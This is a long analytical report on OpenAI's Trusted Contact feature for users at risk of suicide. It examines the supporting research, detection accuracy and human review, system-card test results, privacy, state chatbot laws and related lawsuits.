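Compared with these programs, Trusted Contact lacks a clinician who knows the user, training for the friend and a schedule of further contact. A friend may keep calling after a notification, but OpenAI doesn't arrange it. So results such as the 20 percent reduction in Miller's study shouldn't be taken as a forecast for Trusted Contact.

Trusted Contact could, however, alert someone to a danger that no doctor, relative or friend knew about. Without that alert, the user might get no human help at all. The hospital studies can't measure this benefit because their patients had already come to a hospital's attention.

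### What a notification adds

When an NPR host asked whether Trusted Contact was helping people at risk, Chatterjee answered, "We don't know yet." OpenAI's launch post cites specialists' advice and research on social connection, but no trial of the feature.

OpenAI developed the feature with advice from its network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, its council on well-being, and the American Psychological Association. Their advice probably improved the notification and the guidance for contacts, but it can't show how many friends call after receiving a notification or how users are doing a week later.

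OpenAI's guidance for contacts is sensible, and the company says it is based on third-party expert advice. OpenAI encourages contacts to ask directly about suicide, ask open questions, let the person talk at their own pace and avoid rushing to solve the problem. It also warns them against playing down the person's feelings, for example by saying "it's not that bad."

If the person says yes to the question about suicide, the contact can ask whether they are thinking of hurting themselves today or soon, and what could help them feel safe. OpenAI recommends calling emergency services if the person has a plan to harm themselves or can't stay safe. If the person doesn't want to talk but seems able to stay safe, the contact should respect that and make clear that they can talk later. Either way, OpenAI suggests agreeing on a time to check in again, which is a simple way to provide some of the repeated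 contact that the hospital programs arrange.

Reading a web page is still very different from being trained. A friend may first read it late at night, frightened and about to call the user. The guidance also covers less than a safety plan does. For instance, it doesn't suggest working out what set off the crisis or limiting access to means of suicide. A friend or relative who lives with the user may be well placed to help limit that access.

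OpenAI could learn more by asking trusted contacts whether they reached the user, and asking users some weeks later whether the contact's involvement helped or hurt. Such surveys would be cheap and could reveal obvious problems, but the people with the worst experiences might not answer, and some might have died.

A stronger test would be to promote the feature to a random half of users at risk and compare outcomes between the two halves. Nobody would lose access, because anyone could still enroll in the settings. But the study would have to be very large. Suppose that 5 percent of users at risk would attempt suicide over the study period, and that enrolling cuts this to 4 percent. If everyone in one group enrolled and nobody in the other did, the study would need about 6,700 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If promotion raised enrollment by only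 10 percentage points, the difference between the groups would shrink to 0.1 percentage points, and the study would need about 740,000 people in each group.

ChatGPT has enough users for that, but OpenAI doesn't normally learn who attempts suicide. It would have to ask users or, with their consent, use health records. So it may take a long time to learn whether Trusted Contact prevents suicide attempts, and longer to learn whether it prevents deaths, which are much rarer.

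### Will people who feel like a burden name anyone?

Jennifer Lockman's doubt about Trusted Contact follows closely from the research on feeling like a burden. She told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide "believe that others would be better off without them." To enroll, they have to ask someone for the kind of attention they think they don't deserve. If the sense of being a burden is the stronger of the two feelings in the theory, many of the people at greatest risk may find the feature hardest to use.

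One reply is that feelings of burden and disconnection change. Some studies of hospitalized adolescents linked these feelings to suicidal thoughts on the same or next day, which suggests that the feelings vary. A person who couldn't name anyone today might be able to next month, and someone who enrolled while well wouldn't have to overcome the feeling again for OpenAI to notify their contact. This doesn't help people who have felt like a burden for years.

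Lockman also had doubts about users choosing the contact without a trained provider. A clinician can ask who has stayed calm in the past, who tends to criticize and who picks up the phone at night, while in the settings menu the user just enters a name and an email address. The clinician's questions could matter a great deal for a user whose closest relationship is also the most hostile one.

A user who has a therapist could choose a trusted contact with the therapist's help, and ChatGPT could ask everyone else a few of the same questions. Neither would fully address Lockman's concern, because people who have told nobody about their suicidal thoughts are unlikely to tell a therapist just to set up an app feature. But a person who chooses alone may still choose well, and Lockman saw the feature as another chance to provide human support.

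### When the friend says no

Holly Wilcox's worry about unaccepted invitations also fits the theory. Someone who already suspects that she doesn't belong and is a burden could take a refusal as proof of both. But the friend may have lost a brother to suicide, felt unqualified for the role, or mistaken the invitation for spam.

OpenAI says the user can choose a different adult if the friend declines, but asking a second person is harder after the first has said no. OpenAI's advice to talk to the friend before sending the invitation is more useful, because a friend who declines in conversation can explain why and offer to help in some other way.

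Safety plans mostly avoid this problem. A patient can list several people, none of whom has to agree in advance, and if one doesn't answer, the patient can call the next. Trusted Contact can't copy this completely, because a company shouldn't send a message about suicide to someone who never agreed to receive it. But the feature could let users invite two or three people, so that one refusal would be less likely to leave them without a contact.

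It is unclear how often an unaccepted invitation does harm. Wilcox described a possible harm, and OpenAI hasn't published how many invitations people decline or ignore. The risk is a reason to design the invitation carefully, but it would justify withdrawing the feature only if the harm were common or severe compared with the good that accepted invitations do.

Wilcox's more basic objection is that a friend is the wrong person to rely on. She told NPR that someone who intends to die by suicide needs "a human who's trained in suicide risk assessment" and can get them into care. OpenAI partly agrees, since it tells contacts that they aren't counselors and encourages them to involve a helpline or a professional. A friend can make that call, but this adds a step, and Wilcox would prefer that a trained counselor join the conversation directly.

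### What the feature would have needed from Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg had people who cared about her. In the fall of 2024, she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, Jonathan Rottenberg, is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself. Her parents found her a therapist and took her to doctors about her physical health, and she was very close to her best friend.

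None of them knew how serious her suicidal thoughts were, but she had told ChatGPT. She had used a prompt she found on Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry. Her parents did not learn of the conversations until months after her death in February 2025, when her best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of them.

So the people around her lacked information more than contact, and a notification provides information. Trusted Contact seems most promising for cases like hers, but the research on living alone provides little evidence about them.

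Trusted Contact didn't exist until 15 months after Laura Reiley's daughter died. If it had, she would have had to hear about it and turn it on. Early that fall, she was using ChatGPT for a morning routine, recipes and cover letters, and she might have seen no reason to name a contact. By Thanksgiving, according to her mother, she was using the word "depression." The longer she waited, the more naming a contact would have meant telling someone what she was hiding.

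She would also have had to pick one person, and she was keeping the same secret from all the obvious candidates: her parents and her best friend. The person she picked would have had to accept within a week, perhaps after asking her why she wanted a contact. She would then have had to leave the feature on and keep talking to ChatGPT on the same account, even after it warned her that OpenAI might notify her contact. If OpenAI had sent a notification, the outcome would have depended on how her contact responded and whether she was willing to talk.

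Some of this might have been easier for her than for other users, because a parent in the same house could have come to her room instead of hoping she would answer the phone. But Reiley now thinks her daughter, who had always been successful and seemed competent, was deeply ashamed of her mental health, and shame could have stopped her at the first step. No one can know whether it would have, or whether a notification would have changed what happened.

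ChatGPT gave her a six-step plan that included several of the parts of the safety plans clinicians use. She was to list people to call and identify her triggers and coping strategies, but nobody went through the plan with her. Ursula Whiteside, who read the conversations for NPR, said she would have started by asking about the suicidal thoughts, including when the first one came that morning and what had happened just before.

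Whiteside also thought ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else. It could have told her that many people in her position had found someone to confide in after believing they couldn't. A user who is hiding suicidal thoughts from everyone may need a conversation like that before being invited to name a trusted contact.

Reiley thinks that without ChatGPT her daughter would have confided more in other people and "might be alive today," though she does not believe ChatGPT caused her death. Whiteside told NPR that sharing how she really feels with another person is, for her, an act of recovery. Trusted Contact users do this if they write to their friend when ChatGPT suggests it. If OpenAI sends the notification, the friend learns that something is wrong, but the user still has to decide whether to talk about it.

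## How well OpenAI can tell who is in danger

To decide whether to notify a trusted contact, OpenAI has to judge the danger from what the user types. It can miss an enrolled user who is in serious danger, in which case the contact hears nothing. It can also mistakenly treat someone as being in danger, such as a novelist drafting a scene.

Automated monitoring that misses fewer people in danger usually flags more people who are not. If it flagged every conversation that mentioned suicide, it would miss few people in danger, but it would also flag nurses, students and the bereaved. If it flagged only people who stated a plan, most of its flags would be right, but it would miss everyone who only hinted. Researchers call the share of flags that are right "precision" and the share of real cases that get flagged "recall." OpenAI acknowledged this tradeoff in October 2025 but published neither figure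 for its own system.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Even very accurate software produces many false alarms when it is used to detect something rare. As an illustration, if 0.15 percent of 900 million weekly users are at risk, that is 1.35 million people. The 0.15 percent is OpenAI's estimate, based on what users type. The illustration also assumes a detector that is right 99 percent of the time, both for people at risk and for everyone else.

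1. Of the 1.35 million people at risk, it flags 99 percent, or about 1.34 million, and misses 13,500.
2. Of the other 898.65 million, it wrongly flags 1 percent, or about 8.99 million.
3. It therefore flags about 10.32 million people, of whom 13 percent are at risk.

So 87 percent of the flags would be wrong, although the detector is right about 99 percent of people, because the 1 percent error rate applies to a group more than 600 times as large as the group at risk. With 1.2 billion users, every count would rise by a third, but the share of correct flags would stay at 13 percent.

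The most important factor is the detector's false positive rate, which is how often it flags people who are not at risk. The table varies only that rate and keeps recall at 99 percent.

| Accuracy for people not at risk | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 8.99 million | 13 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 899,000 | 60 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 90,000 | 94 percent |

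OpenAI's real accuracy could be anywhere in this table or outside it. Trusted Contact requires a serious safety concern, which may be rarer than the signs of planning or intent counted in the 0.15 percent. If so, false alarms would be an even larger share of flags at the same accuracy.

### What human review and enrollment change

Trusted Contact covers only enrolled users, and staff check each flag. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 percent of users enroll, that people at risk enroll at the same rate as others, and that reviewers are right 90 percent of the time, both about people at risk and about people who are not.

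| Stage | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags among all users | 1,336,500 | 8,986,500 | 13 percent |
| Flags among enrolled users | 13,365 | 89,865 | 13 percent |
| Notifications after human review | 12,029 | 8,987 | 57 percent |
| Notifications if people at risk are five times as likely to enroll as the average user | 60,143 | 8,933 | 87 percent |

Restricting the feature to enrolled users makes the numbers manageable, but it improves precision only if people at risk are more likely than others to enroll, as in the last row. They may be less likely to enroll, as the students with probable depression at Bristol were.

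Human review helps much more, but it also causes missed cases. Of the 13,500 enrolled users at risk in the third row, the software misses 135 and the reviewers wrongly dismiss about 1,340. The calculation also assumes that reviewers and software make unrelated mistakes. If both mistake convincing fiction for real danger, review will remove fewer false alarms than the table shows. But a reviewer who reads the whole conversation may quickly recognize a school essay.

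Human review protects the contact from false alarms better than it protects the user. ChatGPT warns the user before staff look at the conversation, so all 89,865 people in the second row would learn that OpenAI might notify their contact. For about 81,000 of them, the reviewers would decide not to. An unnecessary warning to the user does less harm than a false alarm to the contact, but it could still upset the user or persuade them to turn the feature off.

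The errors also add up over time. If an enrolled user who is never at risk had a 1 percent chance of being flagged each week, independently of other weeks, the chance of at least one flag in a year would be about 41 percent, and the chance of at least one mistaken notification would be about 5 percent. The errors would probably cluster among certain users, so a crime writer might get several warnings a year while someone who only asks for recipes might get none.

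OpenAI's software probably doesn't make this many mistakes. At ten minutes per case, reviewing the example's roughly 103,000 flags a week would take about 430 full-time reviewers, and OpenAI describes its reviewers as "a small team." Either far fewer than 1 percent of users have enrolled, or the software wrongly flags far fewer than 1 percent of those who have. If it wrongly flags that few, OpenAI may have set a high threshold, which would mean fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

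### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI has published many test results on suicide and self-harm, but they measure how ChatGPT replies, not how well it identifies people in danger. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 gave the response OpenAI wanted in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 percent. Clinicians found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new version than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that its models stayed over 95 percent reliable in longer conversations, where it had earlier admitted that safeguards could weaken.

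On 14 May 2026, a week after Trusted Contact launched, OpenAI announced "safety summaries," short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to later ones. A man might tell ChatGPT on Monday that his family would be better off without him, and on Tuesday ask something that looks harmless by itself. With a summary of Monday's conversation, ChatGPT is more likely to connect the two. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

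In OpenAI's tests of these updates, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50 percent in long single conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, they improved by 39 percent across separate conversations. The second figure is a better guide to the summaries, which are meant to link separate conversations. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

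In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score is good, but a mistake in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations.

None of these figures measures how accurate the notifications are. OpenAI didn't say whether the automated monitoring behind Trusted Contact uses the summaries. If it doesn't, someone who reveals the danger piece by piece could get a careful reply from ChatGPT without their trusted contact being notified.

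### Newer models haven't steadily improved

OpenAI publishes a "system card," a report on safety tests and capabilities, with most new models. One of the tests simulates long conversations with a user at risk of self-harm, in which each of the user's messages depends on the model's last reply. The score is the share of the model's replies that don't break OpenAI's safety policies. The table compares results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 4 May, with those from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August.

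| Model | May card | August card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4 percent | 81.6 percent |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3 percent | 83.9 percent |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | not tested | 85.2 percent |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | not tested | 96.7 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | not tested | 90.1 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | not tested | 91.1 percent |

The two models that appear in both cards scored 7 to 11 points lower in August. OpenAI warns that its tests, graders and policies change, so scores from different cards shouldn't be compared. Within the August card, 9.9 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke the policies, up from 3.3 percent for the June update. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression. It saw no such increase when it tried the new models with real users, and said it would look into the discrepancy. OpenAI designs the test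 conversations to be difficult, so the 9.9 percent isn't an estimate of how often replies fail in ordinary use.

The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, followed a similar pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) lists scores on the simulated self-harm conversations of 97.7 percent for GPT-5.4, 86.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and 85.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model can evidently do worse on this test even if it is better at most other things.

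OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers September's models, gives less detail on the simulated conversations. It reports that the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did about as well as their predecessors. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent. Astra did significantly better than earlier models on all of these tests, some of which included safety information from other conversations. These tests come closer than any others in the cards to measuring whether OpenAI can recognize hidden danger, but they still score the model's response.

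OpenAI ran most of these tests on the models alone, without ChatGPT's other safeguards. A model could reply well or badly to a user in danger whether or not the monitoring flags that user. The scores are therefore useful evidence about what ChatGPT will tell a person in crisis, but only indirect evidence about Trusted Contact.

### Hints and danger that builds slowly

*Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, comes closer to testing detection. The researchers took 400 statements that clinicians had checked, some expressing suicidal ideation and some not, and inserted them at different points in real and synthetic psychotherapy transcripts, after up to 200 turns of conversation. They then asked 49 language models and 8 clinicians to classify each statement.

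The models got worse as the conversations got longer, while the clinicians' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. But the best models started with higher scores than the clinicians, and eight of the nine proprietary models still beat them at 200 turns, so software can be a reasonable first filter. The conversation's content also affected the decline, which was largest when the preceding text was adversarial.

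Repeating the instructions to the model recovered a median of 89 percent of the lost performance in the therapy transcripts, but only 38 percent in an adversarial condition. OpenAI could apply this by having separate software read each conversation with fresh instructions, and it may already do so.

A score of 0.86 on a test like this would mean very low precision among ordinary users. Suppose half the test statements expressed suicidal ideation, and precision and recall were both 0.86. Then 14 percent of the other statements would be wrongly flagged. With the same error rates, if only 0.15 percent of statements expressed suicidal ideation, fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be right. A good test score therefore can't be read as the accuracy of notifications. This isn't a criticism of the clinicians, who weren't screening a billion people.

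Suicidal thoughts are harder to detect when people express them indirectly. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* that people often express these thoughts in private in subtle or conflicted ways. Most datasets come from public forums such as Reddit, where people openly seek help. Software trained on such posts may miss a user who only mentions being tired of everything.

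*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) found a large effect of this kind in a related area. It tested how models respond to simulated users with delusions, and compared explicit scenarios with ones in which the user was vague. The average score for offering safety interventions was 2.89 in the explicit scenarios and 1.55 in the vague ones. The models were also more likely to enable harm when the user was vague. The tests concerned replies to people with delusions, and the models are now more than a year old, so the gap may be a different size for suicide detection in ChatGPT, though it is probably in the same direction.

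More recent models recognize that something is wrong almost every time, at least in simulations, but are less consistent about finding out more. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, evaluated 125 configurations of 33 models on 200 simulated patients, in conversations of up to 20 turns. Some patients revealed a risk only gradually, and some had no risk at all. The average score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgment, but 79.9 for exploring the risk, with a range from 22.1 to 93.1. (Two of the researchers worked at Kivira Health when the study was done, and one of them has since moved to OpenAI.)

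OpenAI's monitoring and reviewers can judge a user's risk only from the conversation, so detection depends partly on whether ChatGPT explores that risk. If it never asks whether the user has a plan, OpenAI may have to guess. Good questions would give OpenAI more information, although a user who knows that staff may read the answers might not give any.

The most worrying result for human review is that any two of the clinicians who rated the K-Bench conversations agreed on the severity of suicide risk only 65.7 percent of the time. They agreed far more often on whether a model had shown sound clinical judgment. Trusted Contact depends on a decision about severity, and OpenAI's reviewers work under time pressure and can't question the user. Their choice is probably simpler than the clinicians' graded scale, so they may agree more often, but the 90 percent accuracy in the example above looks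 optimistic.

Some danger may not be visible in any one message or conversation. *It is the journey not the destination*, a viewpoint by clinicians and researchers, argues that risk often builds up through long use of a chatbot, even if no single reply is unsafe. For example, a person may sleep less and withdraw from others over time. Most tests would miss this gradual change because they score a short scripted exchange. Safety summaries address part of the problem, but they record what the user has typed, and someone who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it.

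### Which mistake is worse

Missing a person in danger is usually much worse than alarming a friend for no reason. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to notify the contact whenever the chance that the user is in danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. By that standard, even the 13 percent precision of the unreviewed flags would be good enough.

This simple comparison leaves out several costs. A trusted contact who gets a message late at night may be terrified, and may call the police to the home of someone who was writing a short story. After two false alarms, the contact may not hurry to answer the third notification, which could be the real one. A user may feel betrayed, especially if the message reveals thoughts they had managed for years and weren't going to act on. (In that case it isn't entirely a false alarm, and a call from a friend might still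 do some good.)

The greatest harm may come from users who stop confiding in ChatGPT. Allison (2026) suggested in *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature can alert a trusted contact* that the people most at risk might find workarounds to avoid detection. This is one commentator's opinion, but even a small effect could matter. In the example with 1 percent of users enrolled, the software misses 135 people at risk. If one in ten of the 13,500 enrolled users at risk began hiding their thoughts from ChatGPT, OpenAI would miss another 1,350, ten times as many. Some of them might also lose the only place where they had been honest about those thoughts.

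On the other hand, friends of someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who had told no one close to her how serious her thoughts were, may have no other way to find out. Enrolled users have also agreed to the feature, presumably because they would rather have an unnecessary call than none, so OpenAI has good reason to accept more false alarms for them than it could if it monitored everyone on the same terms. It would be better still to let users decide, for instance by choosing whether OpenAI should notify their contact at any serious sign or only when the danger seems immediate.

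### Who reads the conversation

Users could reasonably object to human review even if it works well. People type things into ChatGPT that they would not tell a doctor, and a conversation about suicide may also describe a husband's drinking or a sister's illness, though those relatives haven't agreed to let anyone review it. OpenAI describes the reviewers as specially trained, but it doesn't explain in its launch post or main help page whether they are clinicians, how much of the conversation they see or how long they keep any record of it.

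Users are protected mainly by the choice to leave the feature off, OpenAI's warning before any review, and its rule against sharing the conversation with the contact. These safeguards are strong compared with secret monitoring, but a crisis is a poor time to learn how the system works, so OpenAI should explain it clearly when users enroll.

Safety summaries aren't part of Trusted Contact, so they raise a separate privacy objection. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention users having to opt in or being able to turn them off. A note that someone seemed suicidal last week is sensitive even if it is accurate, and "a limited time" could mean days or months. The loss of privacy is easier to justify if the notes disappear quickly and users can see them, but OpenAI hasn't committed to either.

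### What OpenAI keeps about contacts

Users give OpenAI a contact's details before the contact hears about the feature, and the contact may never have used ChatGPT. OpenAI says it keeps the details and a record of the invitation only as long as it needs them to run the feature and manage the relationship, but may keep some longer for legal or security reasons or to prevent abuse. It doesn't specify a number of days on the help page and refers readers to its general privacy policy. It may also process the data outside the contact's country, including in the United States.

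In countries where OpenAI needs a legal basis for using the data, it relies on its "legitimate interests" in providing safety features and protecting people's lives, not on the contact's consent. In exceptional cases involving a serious threat to life, it may also rely on "vital interests." A contact can object by declining the invitation or by removing themselves after accepting.

A friend who is unsure is in an awkward position, because declining also stops the user from adding them later, and OpenAI doesn't list letting the invitation expire as a way to object. To block a later invitation, OpenAI presumably has to keep some record of the person who refused. Letting friends delete their details without ruling out a later invitation would solve most of this.

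The feature uses little data, and OpenAI couldn't notify anyone without it. Most contacts will care far more about the chance to help a friend than about OpenAI having their email address. The main objection is that someone else makes the first decision for them.

### The figures that are missing

As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many Trusted Contact notifications are false alarms, how many people in danger the feature misses, or how long human review takes. OpenAI says it aims to review cases in under an hour, but it hasn't published how often it does so.

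Review times would be the easiest to report. OpenAI must know when the software flagged a conversation and when a notification went out, so it could publish the median and the slowest 5 percent without revealing anything about any user. False alarms are harder to measure, because a friend who calls and hears "I'm fine" can't be sure it's true. Still, OpenAI could publish the share of flags that reviewers reject, and ask users and contacts afterwards whether the notification was warranted.

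Missed cases are the hardest to count. In the first example, about 1 in 66,000 unflagged users is at risk, so staff would have to read the conversations of about 6.6 million of them, chosen at random, to find 100 missed cases, which would be an enormous invasion of privacy. Test accounts are a better approach. Common Sense Media used them to show that notifications to parents often failed to arrive, and OpenAI could let outside researchers test Trusted Contact the same way, using conversations that clinicians had written and rated in advance.

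OpenAI already reports this kind of result for other dangers. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, it tested how well its monitoring flags high-risk activity in biology and cybersecurity, using examples that experts had checked, and the card gives the performance of the whole system. Publishing an overall rate of missed cases for suicide would show users and their friends how much they can rely on the feature. OpenAI might worry that such figures would help people avoid detection, but an overall rate wouldn't reveal which words to avoid.

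## What the law requires and what else companies could do

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact voluntarily. Neither California's nor New York's law on companion chatbots requires the company to offer the feature or publish the feature's error rates. When an adult tells a chatbot that they intend to die, both states require the company to refer them to a crisis service but leave it to the user to make contact.

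### California's SB 243

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026). Much of it concerns minors, but its crisis rules protect adults too. Under *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), a company may let a companion chatbot engage with users only if the company maintains a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal ideation or self-harm to a service such as a hotline or text line. That threshold is lower than the "serious safety concern" OpenAI requires for a notification, because someone with suicidal thoughts but no plan should still get a referral.

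The law defines companion chatbots broadly, though it doesn't mention ChatGPT. The definition covers AI systems that respond in an adaptive, human-like way and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs," including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. ChatGPT remembers details from earlier chats, and Sophie Rottenberg used it as a therapist for months. The law exempts bots for productivity and technical help only if they have no use outside the exempt categories.

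The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also thought the bill could affect some chatbots not designed purely for social use. An industry group, the California Broadband & Video Association, has called the definition too broad and recommended New York's instead, according to a California Assembly analysis of a later bill. So the law probably covers ChatGPT, though a court could decide otherwise.

A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But a user couldn't sue under this law just because they had never heard of Trusted Contact, since the law doesn't require companies to let users name a contact or to make that option visible.

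From 1 July 2027, companies must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and giving the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will post the data online. The reports may contain only the information the law lists, so OpenAI could describe Trusted Contact as part of its protocol but couldn't include how many people have enrolled. The reports also won't include how many users contacted a crisis service after a referral.

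### New York's narrower definition

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. *§ 1701. Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires an AI companion to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service such as 988 when it detects them. The section does not require a named contact or reports to the state.

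It is less clear that this law covers ChatGPT. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

1. Retaining information from earlier sessions to personalize the interaction.
2. Asking unprompted, emotion-based questions that go beyond a direct response.
3. Sustaining an ongoing dialogue about personal matters.

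ChatGPT's memory fits the first condition, and many of its conversations fit the third. It is less clear whether ChatGPT meets the second. OpenAI could also argue that it didn't design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship. The definition depends on how a company designed the system, not on what a user turns it into, and Rottenberg, for example, set up "Harry" herself.

The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI's advertising could make it harder for the company to claim that exemption. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI has promoted ChatGPT for creating self-care plans and managing health care.

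New York defines self-harm as intentional self-injury "with or without the intent to cause death." Any chatbot the law covers should therefore give a referral to a user who injures herself without wanting to die, but OpenAI's descriptions of Trusted Contact don't make clear whether her friend would be notified. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

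OpenAI already trains ChatGPT to refer people to helplines, so users may see little difference whether or not these laws cover it. But if the laws do cover it, a user or the state could take OpenAI to court when ChatGPT fails to make a referral.

### The laws of 2026

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) says twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by mid-2026, although it names only eleven. All of the laws require companies to make reasonable efforts to refer suicidal users to crisis resources. The summary mentions no duty to offer a named contact. Most of the laws exempt systems whose primary purpose isn't companionship, including virtual assistants, so several may not cover ChatGPT.

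Washington's definition resembles California's, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington and Oregon will also require companies to publish yearly reports on their suicide protocols online, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

| Law | Does it cover ChatGPT? | Duty when a user seems suicidal | Reports or audits |
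|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force | Probably | Refer the user to a crisis service | Yearly reports from July 2027 |
| New York's AI companion law, in force | Unclear | Detect the risk and refer the user | None in the section on crises |
| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | Probably | Refer the user | Yearly, online |
| Oregon SB 1546, from January 2027 | Unclear | Refer the user | Yearly, online |
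| California SB 1119, from July 2027 | Probably, but only for minors | Alert the parents | Independent child safety audits |

California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, comes closest to requiring a notification. It will require companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, and said that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools."

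Once SB 1119's duties apply, a company may have to alert the parents of a 17-year-old California student. After she turns 18, it will only have to refer her to a crisis service, unless she has named a trusted contact and the company honors that choice. The difference is easy to defend in principle, because adults have a stronger claim to decide who learns about their health. But her risk may not change on her birthday, and the law doesn't require anyone to tell her that she can now choose a contact.

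SB 1119 also requires companies to assess the risks to minors before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, according to the official summary on CalMatters (2026). Similarly, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that regulation should find errors before the public gets the product. Neither SB 243 nor New York's law on AI companions requires such an assessment for adults.

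New York passed another chatbot law in October 2026, but it too protects minors. It bans chatbots that encourage self-harm, along with other unsafe features, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and respond with appropriate resources, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*.

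### Lawsuits over a failure to alert anyone

The families' lawsuits could create legal duties that legislators haven't. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By late July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) puts the count at 33 by 1 December, which is plausible given the earlier counts, but the Focal is a small local outlet.

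In the case that article describes, Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, is suing over the suicide of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, in April 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says the complaint also calls ChatGPT's safeguards insufficient. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

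Trusted Contact couldn't have helped Mathias, because it didn't exist yet and he was too young for it. OpenAI offered notifications to parents at the time, but only for linked accounts. His father said of ChatGPT, "We were not worried," and parents who aren't worried have little reason to look for a safety setting.

Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, sued on 6 May 2026, the day before Trusted Contact launched. He alleges that OpenAI didn't respond to four "suicide notifications" sent in 2025, according to Tech Observer. His claim concerns warnings sent to OpenAI, while Habib's concerns danger that OpenAI allegedly failed to tell others about.

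OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the families can't use strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective design even if it was careful. They would have to rely on claims such as negligence, which requires them to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

Whether ChatGPT is a product could also affect how the families use Trusted Contact as evidence. In California, plaintiffs generally can't cite a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence. The state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability. If ChatGPT is a product, the families could therefore cite Trusted Contact as evidence that OpenAI could have built something safer earlier. OpenAI could reply that the feature took time to design and that nobody knows whether it works.

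### The states' cases

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, mainly for deceptive marketing. The complaint opens with a reference to OpenAI's parental controls page, followed by "Not so." It alleges that OpenAI markets ChatGPT to families as safe, and that the chatbot has encouraged vulnerable people to die by suicide and collects data from minors "with no parental oversight."

Less than two weeks later, several states subpoenaed OpenAI about user safety. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it would respond constructively. OpenAI also said that, for minors and people in difficult situations, ChatGPT now has "safeguards that direct them to real-world resources and trusted human contacts." If that phrase includes Trusted Contact, OpenAI was citing the feature in its defense five weeks after launch. The defense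 would be stronger if the company could show that many people at risk know about the feature.

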